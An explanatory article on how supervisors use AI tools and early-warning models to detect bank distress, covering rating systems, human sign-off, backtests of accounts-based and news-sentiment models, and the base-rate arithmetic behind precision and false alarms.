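# AI agents in bank supervision and early warning of bank distress, with human sign-off

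## How banks are supervised and where AI enters the work

Bank supervision is the work of a public authority, the supervisor, that checks whether banks are sound and orders changes at those that are not. It exists because a bank can fail quickly, hurting its depositors and borrowers, and because outsiders see little of what a bank has lent and to whom. The supervisor's staff, called examiners or analysts, read a bank's figures and papers, question its managers, inspect its files and rate it. They aim to find problems before they lead to bank distress, meaning a failure, a rescue, a forced merger or an emergency injection of capital.

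Much of bank supervision is reading and arithmetic, and supervisors have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it. Software picks out odd figures in a bank's reports, tracks the tone of news about the bank, and drafts passages of analysis. Banks use similar software themselves, for instance to draft the case for a loan. In both settings, a named person is supposed to approve the result on the record, a step called sign-off, before anyone may use it. The value of this arrangement depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the person signing off notices the errors.

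### Two rating systems

American supervisors rate banks using CAMELS, an acronym for the six components they assess: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1, the best, to 5 (Federal Register, 2026). The FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates US bank examination, announced final revisions to the system on 4 December 2026, but it can only recommend them to its member agencies. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keep using the old version until their agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

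The euro area's counterpart is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which the European Central Bank (ECB) applies to the large banks under its direct supervision. Supervisors score each bank from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) on its business model, governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity, then combine these into an overall score. The process also produces a capital requirement specific to each bank.

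### One bank, one year

A hypothetical mid-sized bank in the euro area has a large book of loans to property developers. At the start of its supervisory year, the ECB sets priorities for the next 12 to 18 months and then draws up an examination programme for each bank that lists the on-site and off-site tasks for the coming 12 months, as the ECB's *How does banking supervision work?* describes. A joint team of ECB and national staff carries out the programme.

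Every quarter, a bank sends its supervisor returns, which are standard tables on capital, loans, losses and funding. Someone has to collect, validate and cross-check them before an analyst can interpret them. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), argues that software can now take over most of this routine work. It also reports that many supervisors still collect data by email, so in some countries the first gain would come from a proper reporting system, without any AI.

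AI is first used at this point in the supervisory year, for anomaly detection, which flags figures that do not fit a bank's own past, its peers or the usual relations between reported items. For example, a bank's developer loans might grow by a fifth in one quarter while the money it has set aside for losses on them falls. The bank may have grown careless, or someone may have entered a number in the wrong row, so the off-site analyst asks the bank about the flagged figures. In its annual report, the ECB (2026) attributes persistent defects in banks' data mainly to misread reporting rules, faulty IT and human error. Since June 2025 it has asked banks to explain significant revisions to their figures. An early-warning model may also use the same returns to estimate how likely the bank is to reach distress within a stated period, such as two years.

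Returns arrive some weeks after the quarter they describe, and the yearly assessment lags much more. The 2025 SREP rested mainly on year-end figures for 2024 and led to decisions that apply in 2026, though teams also consider later information, according to the ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025). The second use of AI, following the news, is attractive mainly because of this delay. Supervisors already use press coverage, rating agencies' reports and equity analysts' recommendations as sources. Software can read far more of this material than an analyst can and give each article a sentiment score, usually from -1 to +1, for how bad or good it sounds for the bank.

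In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections, 40 of them on credit risk, and 77 investigations of the internal models banks use to calculate their capital needs. These two activities produced almost 63% of the new measures that supervisors recorded that year. Off-site analysis helps decide where the inspectors go, but a large part of what supervisors tell banks to fix comes from files and interviews that are not included in quarterly returns.

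At the invented bank, the inspectors sample loan files and find that several valuations of building land are three years old. Their finding feeds into the rating, which the team builds in three phases. First, the team gathers data and decides which risks are material. Then a computer produces an anchor score by giving each indicator a value from 1 to 4 according to fixed thresholds, which the ECB regularly tests against later outcomes. In the third phase, the team studies the bank in depth and may move the score up or down within a set range, but it must write down why. The ECB calls this "constrained judgement", and supervisors were using it well before anyone offered them AI-written text.

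Writing is the third area where AI enters supervisors' work. Supervisors have to explain their scores, report on inspections and give reasons for decisions. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey of 42 financial authorities, reports that supervisors already use AI to draft and edit inspection reports, decision documents and letters to banks, and to summarise news and submissions. The ECB has given its staff AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents.

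A person should sign off on the draft before anyone acts on it. In the SREP, the team first takes responsibility for the score and its rationale. It then presents the draft outcome to the bank's management, and the bank has a right to be heard before a formal decision. The Supervisory Board proposes the complete draft decision, and the ECB's Governing Council adopts it by not objecting. Because this last step requires no active approval, the people who know the bank have to check the facts earlier.

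The invented bank ends its year with a somewhat higher capital requirement and an instruction to revalue its collateral. In a worse case, the supervisor could restrict its business or dividends. In most years, less changes for a bank. In the 2025 round, overall scores improved for 19% of banks, worsened for 6% and stayed the same for the rest.

The FFIEC's review of the academic literature, as summarised in the Federal Register notice, found that the CAMELS ratings examiners assign contain information about a bank's condition that balance sheets and other public material do not readily show. US agencies also reviewed their ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that the management grade had influenced the overall rating more than any other component. Software working from banks' returns can probably judge management less well than it can any other component. The proposal of May 2026 would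 remove the instruction to give the management grade special consideration, so the overall rating might depend more on information that a model can also use.

### When one draft rests on another

Each loan file that inspectors review holds a credit memo, in which the bank sets out the case for or against lending to a client. An inspector who wants to know why the bank made a loan will read this memo. The ECB's list of sources does not include credit memos by name, but it does include many kinds of internal documents, from risk reports to memos for the bank's management body.

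Suppose a language model at the bank drafted the memo using the developer's revenue from the wrong year, and a loan officer signed it. Months later, an inspector asks the supervisor's own AI system to summarise 60 such memos, and the summary repeats the revenue figure with a correct reference to page 4. The inspector follows the reference, finds the number there, and signs as well. Both people compared a text with the text it came from, but only the developer's accounts would have shown the error. The supervisor's system summarised the memo correctly, so a test of its summaries against the memos would find no error.

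### Four kinds of software

People call all of the following AI, and they fail in different ways.

A statistical classifier takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a probability or a label. Most early-warning models are classifiers. They take data on a bank's capital, bad loans, profit and funding and return, for example, a 6% chance of distress within two years. The user picks a threshold, and the model flags every bank whose probability is above it. A lower threshold catches more banks that are heading for trouble but also flags more that are not. Simple sentiment tools are classifiers that take text as input. Because a classifier's output is a number or a label, anyone who later knows what happened to the banks can count its mistakes.

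A language model is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that reads and writes prose. It builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is usually sensible, but sometimes it contains a false statement, called a hallucination, in the same confident tone, so readers cannot detect the error from the wording alone.

A retrieval assistant searches a store of documents, such as the supervisor's own rulebook, and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages and cites them. Prenio describes several authorities that are building such assistants for their regulations, and writes of one that its citations do away with the "black-box" problem. That seems too strong. Citations help the reader check where a statement comes from, but they don't show whether the search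 missed a relevant passage or an exception two paragraphs further down.

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools such as databases, search or calculators to complete a task. An agent asked why a bank's liquidity fell might query the bank's regulatory returns, work out which deposits left, search the news for that week and write an explanation. An error at any step can spoil the steps after it. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the whole chain is right about 82% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final explanation is unlikely to be able to tell which step failed, so it matters whether the agent logs its steps and whether anyone reads the log.

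The label "agent" is unreliable because some research papers apply it to simple sentiment classifiers, which don't plan or call tools. Results from these papers are evidence about classifiers, even when the titles mention agents.

### Three forms of sign-off

Human sign-off can also take quite different forms, the strictest of which is approval of each output. One authority in Prenio's survey is developing a tool to review banks' recovery plans, the documents in which banks explain how they would restore themselves under severe stress. The tool checks whether the required elements are present, classifies them, gives reasons and marks points that need a closer look. Supervisors then make the final evaluation. They can catch any error they notice, but they save little time if they trace every statement to its source, and if they skim, they mostly check the style.

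Reviewing only a sample takes less work. The ECB has adopted this approach outside AI. It reports that since January 2026 it has given a fast-track assessment to certain standardised securitisations, deals by which a bank passes credit risk on to investors, and that it plans to check a sample of them afterwards. Sampling is a good way to measure how often a process goes wrong but a poor way to stop a particular mistake. Suppose 10 of 200 drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer reads 20 at random. On average, the reviewer finds one of the ten. About one time in three, the sample contains none of them, and the process wrongly appears free of serious errors.

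The loosest form of human sign-off lets the AI's output take effect and keeps a person able to intervene afterwards. That person will hear about an unduly harsh finding because the bank will complain, with lawyers if necessary. But the bank will not complain about an unduly mild finding, which is usually the more dangerous error for a supervisor. The bank's right to be heard before a decision also exposes harsh errors more than mild ones.

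Whatever its form, a statement that somebody reviewed a text conveys little by itself. For example, the acknowledgements in the World Bank paper by Dohotaru and colleagues state that generative AI drafted some sections and that the Bank reviewed them for accuracy and validity, but not which sections these were, who reviewed them or what they were checked against. In the paper's passage on routine supervisory work, two consecutive sentences make the same point in nearly the same words. The repetition is harmless, and a person may well have written both sentences, but it remained after the review.

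### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe the performance of a model that flags banks. The table shows a hypothetical early-warning model applied to 1,000 banks, 10 of which became distressed in the following two years.

| | Distress followed | No distress followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the bank | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Model did not flag the bank | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

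The base rate is the share of all observations that are distress events, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of distress events that the model flagged beforehand, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy observations that it flagged, 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that preceded distress, 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

An 80% hit rate with 10% false alarms sounds respectable, and yet more than nine flags in ten are wrong. The cause is the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, and

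precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 1%, healthy banks so outnumber the others that false alarms on even a small share of them exceed the correct warnings. In a group where 10% of banks reach distress, the same model's precision rises to 47%. This matters for reading backtests, which test a model on past events that it was not trained on. Researchers often add extra failed banks to a sample because real failures are scarce, and precision in such a sample is a poor guide to the precision an analyst would see in practice. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more misleading. In the table, a model that never flagged any bank would score 99%, against just under 90% for the model that caught eight of the ten distressed banks.

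In the same table, the model raises 107 flags, eight of them for troubled banks. An analyst responsible for sign-off who dismissed every flag would be right 93% of the time but would miss all eight, and after some months of false alarms the temptation to do so must be strong. The model does not flag the other two troubled banks, so an approval step that covers only flags cannot catch them.

Drafted text is hard to evaluate with this kind of counting because a ten-page credit memo is rarely right or wrong as a whole. Testers have to agree on what counts as a wrong statement, an unsupported statement or an omission, and then count each one. Omissions are the hardest to count because somebody has to read the underlying file without the draft to know what the draft left out.

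## Backtests of models that use accounts and market data

Researchers have backtested early-warning models on American bank failures going back to the 1860s and on the European banking crisis that began in 2008. The better models rank banks by risk quite well, but they are much worse at producing a short list in which most of the banks do get into trouble. The results also depend heavily on choices people make before fitting a model.

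### How to build an early-warning model

*A framework for early-warning modeling with an application to banks* (Lang, Peltonen and Sarlin, 2018), an ECB working paper, sets out the steps for building an early-warning model and applies them to banks in the European Union (EU).

The builder of a model first has to define distress. Outright failures are rare in the EU, so Lang and colleagues also counted state aid, defaults, and mergers in which the target's bad assets exceeded its capital and reserves or the buyer received state aid within a year. *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (Suss and Treitel, 2019) used British supervisors' confidential risk scores for banks and treated a score of 8 or more on a ten-step scale as distress. *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe* (Malikkidou and Strohbach, 2025), a European Banking Authority staff paper, counted a bank as weak when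 its capital, leverage or liquidity ratio fell below a warning level. For the main capital ratio, that level was half a percentage point above what supervisors require and recommend.

These definitions lead to very different base rates. Suss and Treitel report average distress of 56.7% in their sample, which covers the financial crisis, whereas about 0.3% of American banks fail in a typical year. A supervisor can therefore infer almost nothing about precision under one definition from precision measured under another.

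For their indicators, Lang and colleagues collected about 175 ratios from banks' public statements and added figures on each country's banking sector and economy. They had to leave out non-performing loans, an obvious candidate, because too few banks published them. They also lagged quarterly accounts by two quarters and market prices by one, to match what an analyst would have had at the time. Market prices are available sooner than accounts, but only listed banks have share prices, and many small banks are unlisted.

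The horizon is the period over which the model should give warning. Lang and colleagues chose eight quarters and marked all eight before an event as "pre-distress". They removed the distress quarters and the four that followed, since a bank in the middle of a rescue looks different from one heading towards it.

Fitting comes fourth. The standard method is logistic regression, which multiplies each indicator *x* by a weight *β*, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

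*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)).

With so many candidate indicators and only 81 distressed banks in the fitting sample, an ordinary regression would pick up chance patterns in the data. Lang and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. To set the penalty, they split the observations into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used once for scoring.

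Of the eleven indicators that remained in the model, only three describe the bank itself: tangible equity over assets, interest costs over liabilities, and reserves for bad loans over assets. The other eight, which include credit growth, house prices and the government bond yield, have the same value for every bank in a country. Much of the model's signal therefore probably reflects which countries are in trouble and when.

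The builder then sets a threshold above which the model flags a bank, and tests the model on later years. For each quarter from early 2006 to the end of 2014, Lang and colleagues fitted the model only on earlier data and then predicted that quarter. A simpler design is to split the data once. In a thesis on American banks, Shakiba (2026) fitted five models on data from 2001–2010 and tested them on data from 2011 onward.

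Splitting observations at random is riskier because the same bank can appear in both the fitting and the test data, a few months apart and with nearly identical accounts. The model is then in effect tested on data it was fitted to. Suss and Treitel call this data leakage and avoided it by keeping banks and quarters separate between the two sets. They say most other work in the area does not do this, which is a reason to discount very high scores from small studies.

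### What simple accounts predict in the United States

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, tested how well a few figures from public accounts would have predicted American bank failures. They counted only failure as distress. Their data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. Of about 37,000 banks, more than 5,000 failed.

Their main model is a plain linear regression. For the modern period, it measures insolvency risk by net income over assets, and reliance on expensive funding that can leave quickly by time deposits and wholesale borrowing over assets. It also includes the product of these two ratios, the bank's growth over three years, its age, GDP growth and inflation. The economists fitted the model on the first ten years of each period and predicted what came next, then repeated this with one more year of data each time.

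The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failing bank a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The table gives the scores for years not used to fit the model, with base rates in brackets.

| Failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.851 (0.8%) | 0.945 (0.34%) |
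| 3 years | 0.810 (2.5%) | 0.869 (0.97%) |
| 5 years | 0.775 (4.1%) | 0.805 (1.5%) |

In the modern period, a model using only income over assets and the bank's age scores 0.942 at one year, so all the other inputs together add almost nothing. This is strong evidence that a supervisor can already rank banks well with a spreadsheet.

Precision is lower, as expected when failures are rare. At a threshold so strict that it catches only a tenth of modern failures a year ahead, about 47% of flags are correct, and a looser threshold lowers that share. Banks in the worst 5% on both insolvency risk and funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with 1% for all banks.

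Which banks look risky also depends on the forecast horizon. Failing banks' assets typically grew by about a third in real terms between ten and three years before failure, and then shrank. The banks with the weakest growth are the most likely to fail one year ahead, but at three to five years, the fastest-growing banks are also at high risk. A model tuned to predict failure in the next twelve months therefore tends to flag banks that are already in decline, when the bad loans have been made and a supervisor has fewer options.

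Before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, bank failures with large deposit outflows were about as predictable from accounts as other failures, even though depositors can panic about a sound bank. In a later review of the evidence, *Bank Failures* (2026), the same three economists conclude that failures with and without runs almost always stem from weak fundamentals.

### Where to set the threshold

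To set the threshold, someone has to state how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Lang and colleagues do this with a policymaker's loss function. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, as before, it reads

*L* = *μb*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *μ*)(1 − *b*)*f*.

The first term covers misses and the second covers false alarms. The weight *μ* lies between 0 and 1. At *μ* = 0.9, one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, because the weights on misses and false alarms are 0.9 and 0.1.

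For a bank with a true distress probability *p*, the expected loss is *μp* if it is left unflagged and (1 − *μ*)(1 − *p*) if it is flagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than 1 − *μ*, so the best threshold should be 10% when *μ* is 0.9 and 20% when *μ* is 0.8. Lang and colleagues searched for the best thresholds in their data and found similar values, 8.9% and 19.3%.

Correia and colleagues report hit and false alarm rates for American banks at a range of thresholds, using the model fitted to the whole modern period. The table below converts those rates into counts for 100,000 yearly observations, of which 340 end in failure. The last three columns give the weighted total of misses and false alarms, with each false alarm counted as one and each miss given one of three weights.

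| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Miss = 9 (*μ* = 0.9) | Miss = 49 (*μ* = 0.98) | Miss = 99 (*μ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 14,350 | 14,600 | 15,500 | 16,600 |
| 2.5% | 46 | 3,990 | 4,400 | 6,200 | **8,500** |
| 4% | 73 | 2,090 | 2,700 | **5,700** | 9,300 |
| 10% | 166 | 400 | **1,900** | 8,500 | 16,800 |
| Flag nobody | 340 | 0 | 3,100 | 16,700 | 33,700 |

As the weight on misses rises, the best of these thresholds falls from 10% to 4% and then to 2.5%. If a miss counts as only nine false alarms, a threshold of 2.5% is worse than having no model, because analysts would investigate almost 4,000 healthy banks. Lang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.9 because they judged that missed distress costs society considerably more than a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up only a few days of an analyst's time, the right weight could be much higher.

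The rule of 1 − *μ* would have set the last two thresholds at 2% and 1%, lower than those in the table. The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, but these are not. Judging by the published rates, only about 0.2% of the banks to which the linear model gave a risk between 1% and 2.5% failed. The logistic version underestimated the risk in the same band, where about 3% failed. A model can therefore rank banks well and still give probabilities that an analyst should not take literally.

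### How the European model performed

The model by Lang and colleagues missed 16.7% of pre-distress quarters and raised false alarms in 29.3% of calm ones on the data used to fit it. In the step-by-step test from 2006, misses rose to 31% and false alarms fell to 22.1%. About 33% of the quarters it flagged were followed by distress within the horizon, against a base rate of 13.4%. These figures count quarters rather than banks, so a bank flagged in five of its eight pre-distress quarters adds five hits and three misses, even though its supervisor would have had ample warning.

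That test still somewhat favours the model. Lang and colleagues re-estimated the weights each quarter but kept the same eleven indicators, which they had selected using data up to 2014. Nobody in 2006 could have known which indicators would matter in the coming crisis. They ran a second version that also reselected the indicators each quarter. Its miss rate was 23.5% and its false alarm rate was 38.6%. The probability of distress after a flag was 25%, only eight percentage points above the base rate of 17%.

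They summarise the difference as relative usefulness, which is the gain from using the model rather than ignoring it, as a share of the largest possible gain. It was 34.6% with the fixed indicators and 18.4% with the changing ones. They find the lower figure encouraging because the data contain hardly any distress before 2008. The lower figure is also the fairer estimate of how useful the model would have been to a supervisor just before the crisis.

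The model looks better when compared with the ECB's 2014 Comprehensive Assessment. The ECB ran this check of banks' assets, combined with a stress test, before it took over supervision of the euro area's large banks. Twenty-five banks fell short, and the model had no data for six of them. It flagged nine of the remaining 19, placed seven more among its 20 riskiest but below the threshold, and missed three. The predictions used bank accounts from the end of 2013, but the model's weights were estimated from the full dataset, so this was not a true out-of-sample forecast.

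Silo AI's *Machine Learning to identify bank distress at the European Central Bank*, an undated web page, contrasts the model's team of three with the more than 7,000 people who worked on the assessment. It also states that the ECB still uses the model, but this is self-reported, and Sarlin co-founded Silo AI. The staffing comparison makes the model look better than it should, because a ranking of banks does not establish how much capital each one lacks.

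### Do more complex models do better?

Logistic regression gives each indicator one fixed weight, unless the builder adds combinations of indicators by hand. A decision tree splits banks by a series of questions, such as whether equity is below 5% of assets and, if so, whether funding costs are rising. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each built on a different random part of the data. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the indicators through layers of weighted sums and can fit irregular patterns, but they usually need more data than bank failures provide.

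Suss and Treitel ran the most careful comparison here. They tested six methods of predicting distress one year ahead, using 3,181 quarterly observations of 170 British banks and building societies between 2006 and 2012, and repeated the tests ten times with different splits of the data. The random forest significantly outperformed the other methods, including logistic regression, and its lead grew as they gave more weight to missed cases of distress. Combining all six models worked better than the random forest alone.

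The forest's most important input was average real earnings in the UK, which are the same for every bank in a given quarter. They can help identify when a crisis occurs but cannot rank banks unless combined with data that differ between banks. The sample contains only one crisis, and nobody knows whether earnings would matter as much in the next. Suss and Treitel also acknowledge that the forest is less transparent than a logistic model. A supervisor can read off from a logistic model how much a capital increase would lower a bank's risk, but a forest requires additional tools to estimate each input's contribution.

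In the more recent test by Malikkidou and Strohbach, a random forest again performed best, ahead of logistic regression, a neural network and a single decision tree. They used data on 176 large European banks from 2017 to 2023 and tested the models on later quarters as well as on held-out observations. Rebalancing the sample to give rare distress events more weight significantly improved every model's detection of distress. However, the models predict thin headroom above capital requirements, in years when European banks were mostly profitable and well capitalised. Equity is one of the strongest predictors, so the random forest is partly using low capital to predict low capital. Its forecasts can help a supervisor plan work, but they are little guide to which banks would fail.

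Neural networks have a mixed record. Malikkidou and Strohbach cite two American studies. One ranked neural networks among the best methods but did not test a random forest, while the other tested both and favored the random forest. Lang and colleagues cite a broad comparison that found no single best technique. Bei concludes that simpler models for monitoring whole banking systems can match or surpass machine learning and deep learning while being more transparent. *A new approach to Early Warning Systems for small European banks* (Bräuning, Malikkidou and colleagues, 2019) uses a single decision tree, which an analyst can follow by hand.

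Small studies tend to report the best results. *Enhancing Bankruptcy Prediction of Banks through Advanced Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) reports 90% accuracy for a random forest on a sample of 44 active and 21 bankrupt Turkish banks. Labelling every bank in that sample as sound would have been 68% accurate. The paper's second sample, of Indonesian rural banks, has equal numbers of failures and survivors, a far higher failure rate than supervisors see in practice.

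Random forests probably predict better when the data are rich and distress is defined broadly. For outright failure in the United States, one ratio and the bank's age already score 0.942, which leaves little room to improve the ranking of banks. The comparisons use different banks, periods and definitions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the forests' advantage comes from the method rather than the setting.

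### Anomaly detection on supervisory returns

Unlike all the models described so far, anomaly detection does not need past cases of distress to fit to, which makes it attractive where failures are rare.

The simplest method compares a bank with its peers. Suppose similar banks increased their developer loans by about 2% in a quarter, with a typical spread of 3 percentage points, and one bank reports a 20% increase. That is six spreads above the norm, so the software puts the bank at the top of the list. The result depends on which banks count as peers. If the software compared a specialist property lender with ordinary savings banks, it would flag the lender every quarter.

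Other checks test the relations between items. Some relations must hold exactly, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, so a break almost always means a reporting error. Others usually hold, such as provisions rising with bad loans, and a break may mean that a bank is putting off recognising its losses.

An isolation forest examines many items together. It picks an item at random, splits the banks at a random value of that item, and repeats this until each bank is alone. A bank with an odd combination of figures takes few splits to separate, so a low average number of splits over many random trees marks it as unusual. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each return into a handful of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns to rebuild common patterns well, so a large error suggests an uncommon one. Both methods can find combinations that no one thought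 to write a rule for, but neither gives a plain reason for flagging a bank.

All these methods work less well when most banks loosen their lending at the same time, because loose lending then looks normal and a cautious bank looks unusual. Comparing a bank with its own past helps for a while, until the boom has lasted long enough to become the baseline.

The missing labels also make anomaly detection hard to test. A supervisor can plant known errors in old returns and count how many the software finds, or have analysts follow up a sample of flagged and unflagged banks. Published results from supervisors on either kind of test are hard to find. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes a design in which one AI agent looks for erroneous values in statistical data, a second estimates missing values and a third checks the estimates before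 a person validates them. The paper doesn't give a count of errors found or missed.

*Beyond CAMELS ratios* gives numbers, though they come from the system's proposers and not from an authority. Its anomaly engine compares American banks with their peers using quarterly returns from 2002 to 2025. When it queued the most unusual 10% of banks for review, it flagged 90% of 21 failures between 2016 and 2025 at least a year ahead. The data cover 4,978 institutions, so a tenth of them is about 500 banks, while failures of this kind averaged two a year. The queue may be a worthwhile way to decide whose returns to read first, but it gives only a very weak warning about any particular bank. The paper also proposes adding market prices and news, but the 90% comes from the accounts alone.

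### What a backtest cannot show

Of the 26 failures, the same test left out five that were caused by fraud. This is understandable, since a model that reads accounts has little useful information when the accounts are false. But five is a large share, and if the engine caught none of them, its hit rate for all 26 failures would be about 73%.

A backtest measures performance only on the kinds of failure in its data. In the American records for 1993 to 2024, deposits fell by more than 7.5% immediately before only 16% of failures. The model of Correia and colleagues ranks those banks well, with an AUC of 0.92, but such failures are rare, so even at a threshold that catches only a tenth of them, just 7% of the flags are correct. European tests cover an even narrower range of failures, since most of the distress in their data comes from a single crisis. If the next wave of failures starts with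 a type of asset or funding that older returns do not record separately, testing on those returns will not reveal the gap.

Banks that were saved from failure are harder to handle in a backtest. Suss and Treitel note that supervisors often deal with distress before the market or the public hears of it. Suppose a model flags 20 banks, and supervisors make four of them raise capital in time to prevent failure. A backtest that counts failures will record those four as false alarms, although they may be the most valuable flags. A model refitted on these records will then underestimate the danger of the same warning signs. Banks that know which ratios a model uses may also manage those ratios to avoid being flagged.

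Using supervisors' risk scores as the target avoids part of this problem, because a bank can count as distressed without failing. But the model then reproduces the supervisors' judgement, including their mistakes. Suss and Treitel themselves ask whether British supervisors scored banks competently in the run-up to the crisis.

Slow supervision can distort the results in the opposite direction. In the United States today, the decision to close a bank rests mostly with its supervisors, and Correia and colleagues point out that their delays may make failures easier to predict. If a bank has been insolvent for a year before anyone closes it, a model that flags it during that year is counted as having predicted the failure. Part of the high score at one year may reflect how long supervisors wait to close insolvent banks.

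For the same reason, a high hit rate does not show that supervisors would have learned anything new from the model. An examiner would probably already have been worried about a bank with heavy losses and rising funding costs. A fair test would compare the model's flags with the supervisor's watch list on the same date and count the troubled banks that only the model had flagged.

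## Backtests of news and sentiment monitoring

Software that monitors the news might warn of bank distress earlier than software that reads quarterly accounts. The evidence for news monitoring is much more limited than the evidence for using accounts, and the most detailed test of news monitoring includes only seven distress events.

Cassandra is a prototype that forecasts bank distress from news headlines alone. Its developers, Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues, work at the ECB but write in their own name. They call it a proof of concept in *Predicting bank’s distress using AI and NLP on financial news* (2025), and the results come from their own tests.

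### How Cassandra turns headlines into a forecast

The team collected more than 15 million news items from 2007 to 2023, from services such as Reuters, Bloomberg and Dow Jones and from the ECB's own press compilations. They used only the headlines, because analysing full articles would have taken too much computing power. A small language model then separated business news from everything else.

The team next linked each headline to a bank using named entity recognition, which finds the names of organisations, people and places in a text. It can pick out Monte Paschi in a headline about the Italian bank's privatisation, but it also links UBS to a headline about UBS analysts raising their price target for Apple, although the news is about Apple. To remove such headlines, the team searched for word sequences that recurred in them, checked the patterns by eye and deleted the headlines that matched.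 The team assigned headlines about a whole country to all of its banks.

Several agencies often report the same event in different words, which would cause one piece of bad news to be counted several times. The team used a language model, T5, to rate how similar two headlines were in meaning, and kept only the longer one if the score exceeded a set threshold. Before removing irrelevant and duplicate headlines, the team had linked about 304,000, of which roughly 174,000 were about a particular bank. Even at that stage, the bank-specific headlines averaged fewer than five per bank per month across 191 banks and 197 months.

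Cassandra then uses 28 scorers to rate each headline from -1 to +1. The developers call these scorers agents, but they are classifiers. Three use word lists to add up points for good and bad words. Eight are language models trained by other organisations, including Llama 2, Mistral and FinBERT, a model for financial text. The team also built two neural networks and trained them on 10,000 headlines it had labelled positive, neutral or negative. The better one matched the labels on 85% of test headlines. The remaining scorers combine or reweight the others.

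The in-house networks were worth building because general tools misclassify supervisory language. The headline "Eurobank's NPEs fell by eur 3.7 billion" is good news, because NPEs (non-performing exposures) are mostly loans that borrowers are not repaying as agreed. The word lists and ready-made models tended to treat "fell" as bad news, while the in-house networks could handle the technical meaning. These errors don't cancel out over time, because a bank that spends three years getting rid of bad loans will generate many such headlines, making recovering banks in particular look worse. Cassandra as a whole seems to have avoided this at the National Bank of Greece, where its risk estimate fell between 2019 and 2022 as the bank sold bad loans.

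Some scorers multiply the sentiment by a weight for the type of risk. The developers chose these weights by judgement, giving 5 to credit risk and 1 to governance. Liquidity and funding has a weight of 2 in their paper and 7 in their slides.

The software turns the scores into 503 features, such as the average sentiment over the past 30 or 365 days, the number of consecutive negative days and the volume of news. At the end of each month, a model uses these features to estimate each bank's probability of distress two months later. The team fitted six types of model on data from 2007–2015, tuned them on 2016–2018 and tested them on 2019–2023.

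### Six hits and 487 false alarms

The test years contain 4,958 observations, each covering one bank in one month. Seven of them count as distress, a base rate of 0.14%. The table gives the published hits and false alarms, with precision and accuracy calculated from them.

| Model | Hits (of 7) | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 6 | 487 | 1.2% | 90.2% |
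| Deep neural network | 6 | 328 | 1.8% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 5 | 253 | 1.9% | 94.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 424 | 0.7% | 91.4% |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 324 | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 99.9% |

For the boosted trees, precision is 6/(6 + 487), or about 1.2%. This is almost nine times the base rate, but about 99 flags in 100 are still wrong. The test period lasts 53 months and covers about 94 banks in an average month. A supervisor using the boosted trees would have received about nine flags a month and a correct one about every nine months. The neural network caught as many events with about six flags a month.

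This way of counting somewhat understates the models' performance. Lang and colleagues marked all eight quarters before an event as pre-distress, but Cassandra's data mark only a single month, two months before the event. A model that flags a bank every month for a year before it fails therefore scores one hit and eleven false alarms. If the boosted trees did this for all six banks they caught, 66 of their 487 false alarms would be early or repeated warnings, and the other 421 would still be false. About 15% of all their flags would then be useful.

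The slides report an "accuracy rate of 85%", but none of the models in the table has that accuracy in the usual sense. The figure is almost certainly the hit rate, since 6/7 is 85.7%. It is based on seven observations and is not the probability that a flagged bank is in trouble.

Nor is it a reliable forecast of the share of future events that Cassandra would catch. Let *p* be the model's true hit rate. The chance of catching at least six events out of seven is

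7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷,

which is only 2.5% when *p* is 42%. The chance of catching six or fewer is 1 − *p*⁷, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 99.6%. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 42% to over 99%. Even this range assumes that the seven events are independent, and the bank collapses of March 2023 were not.

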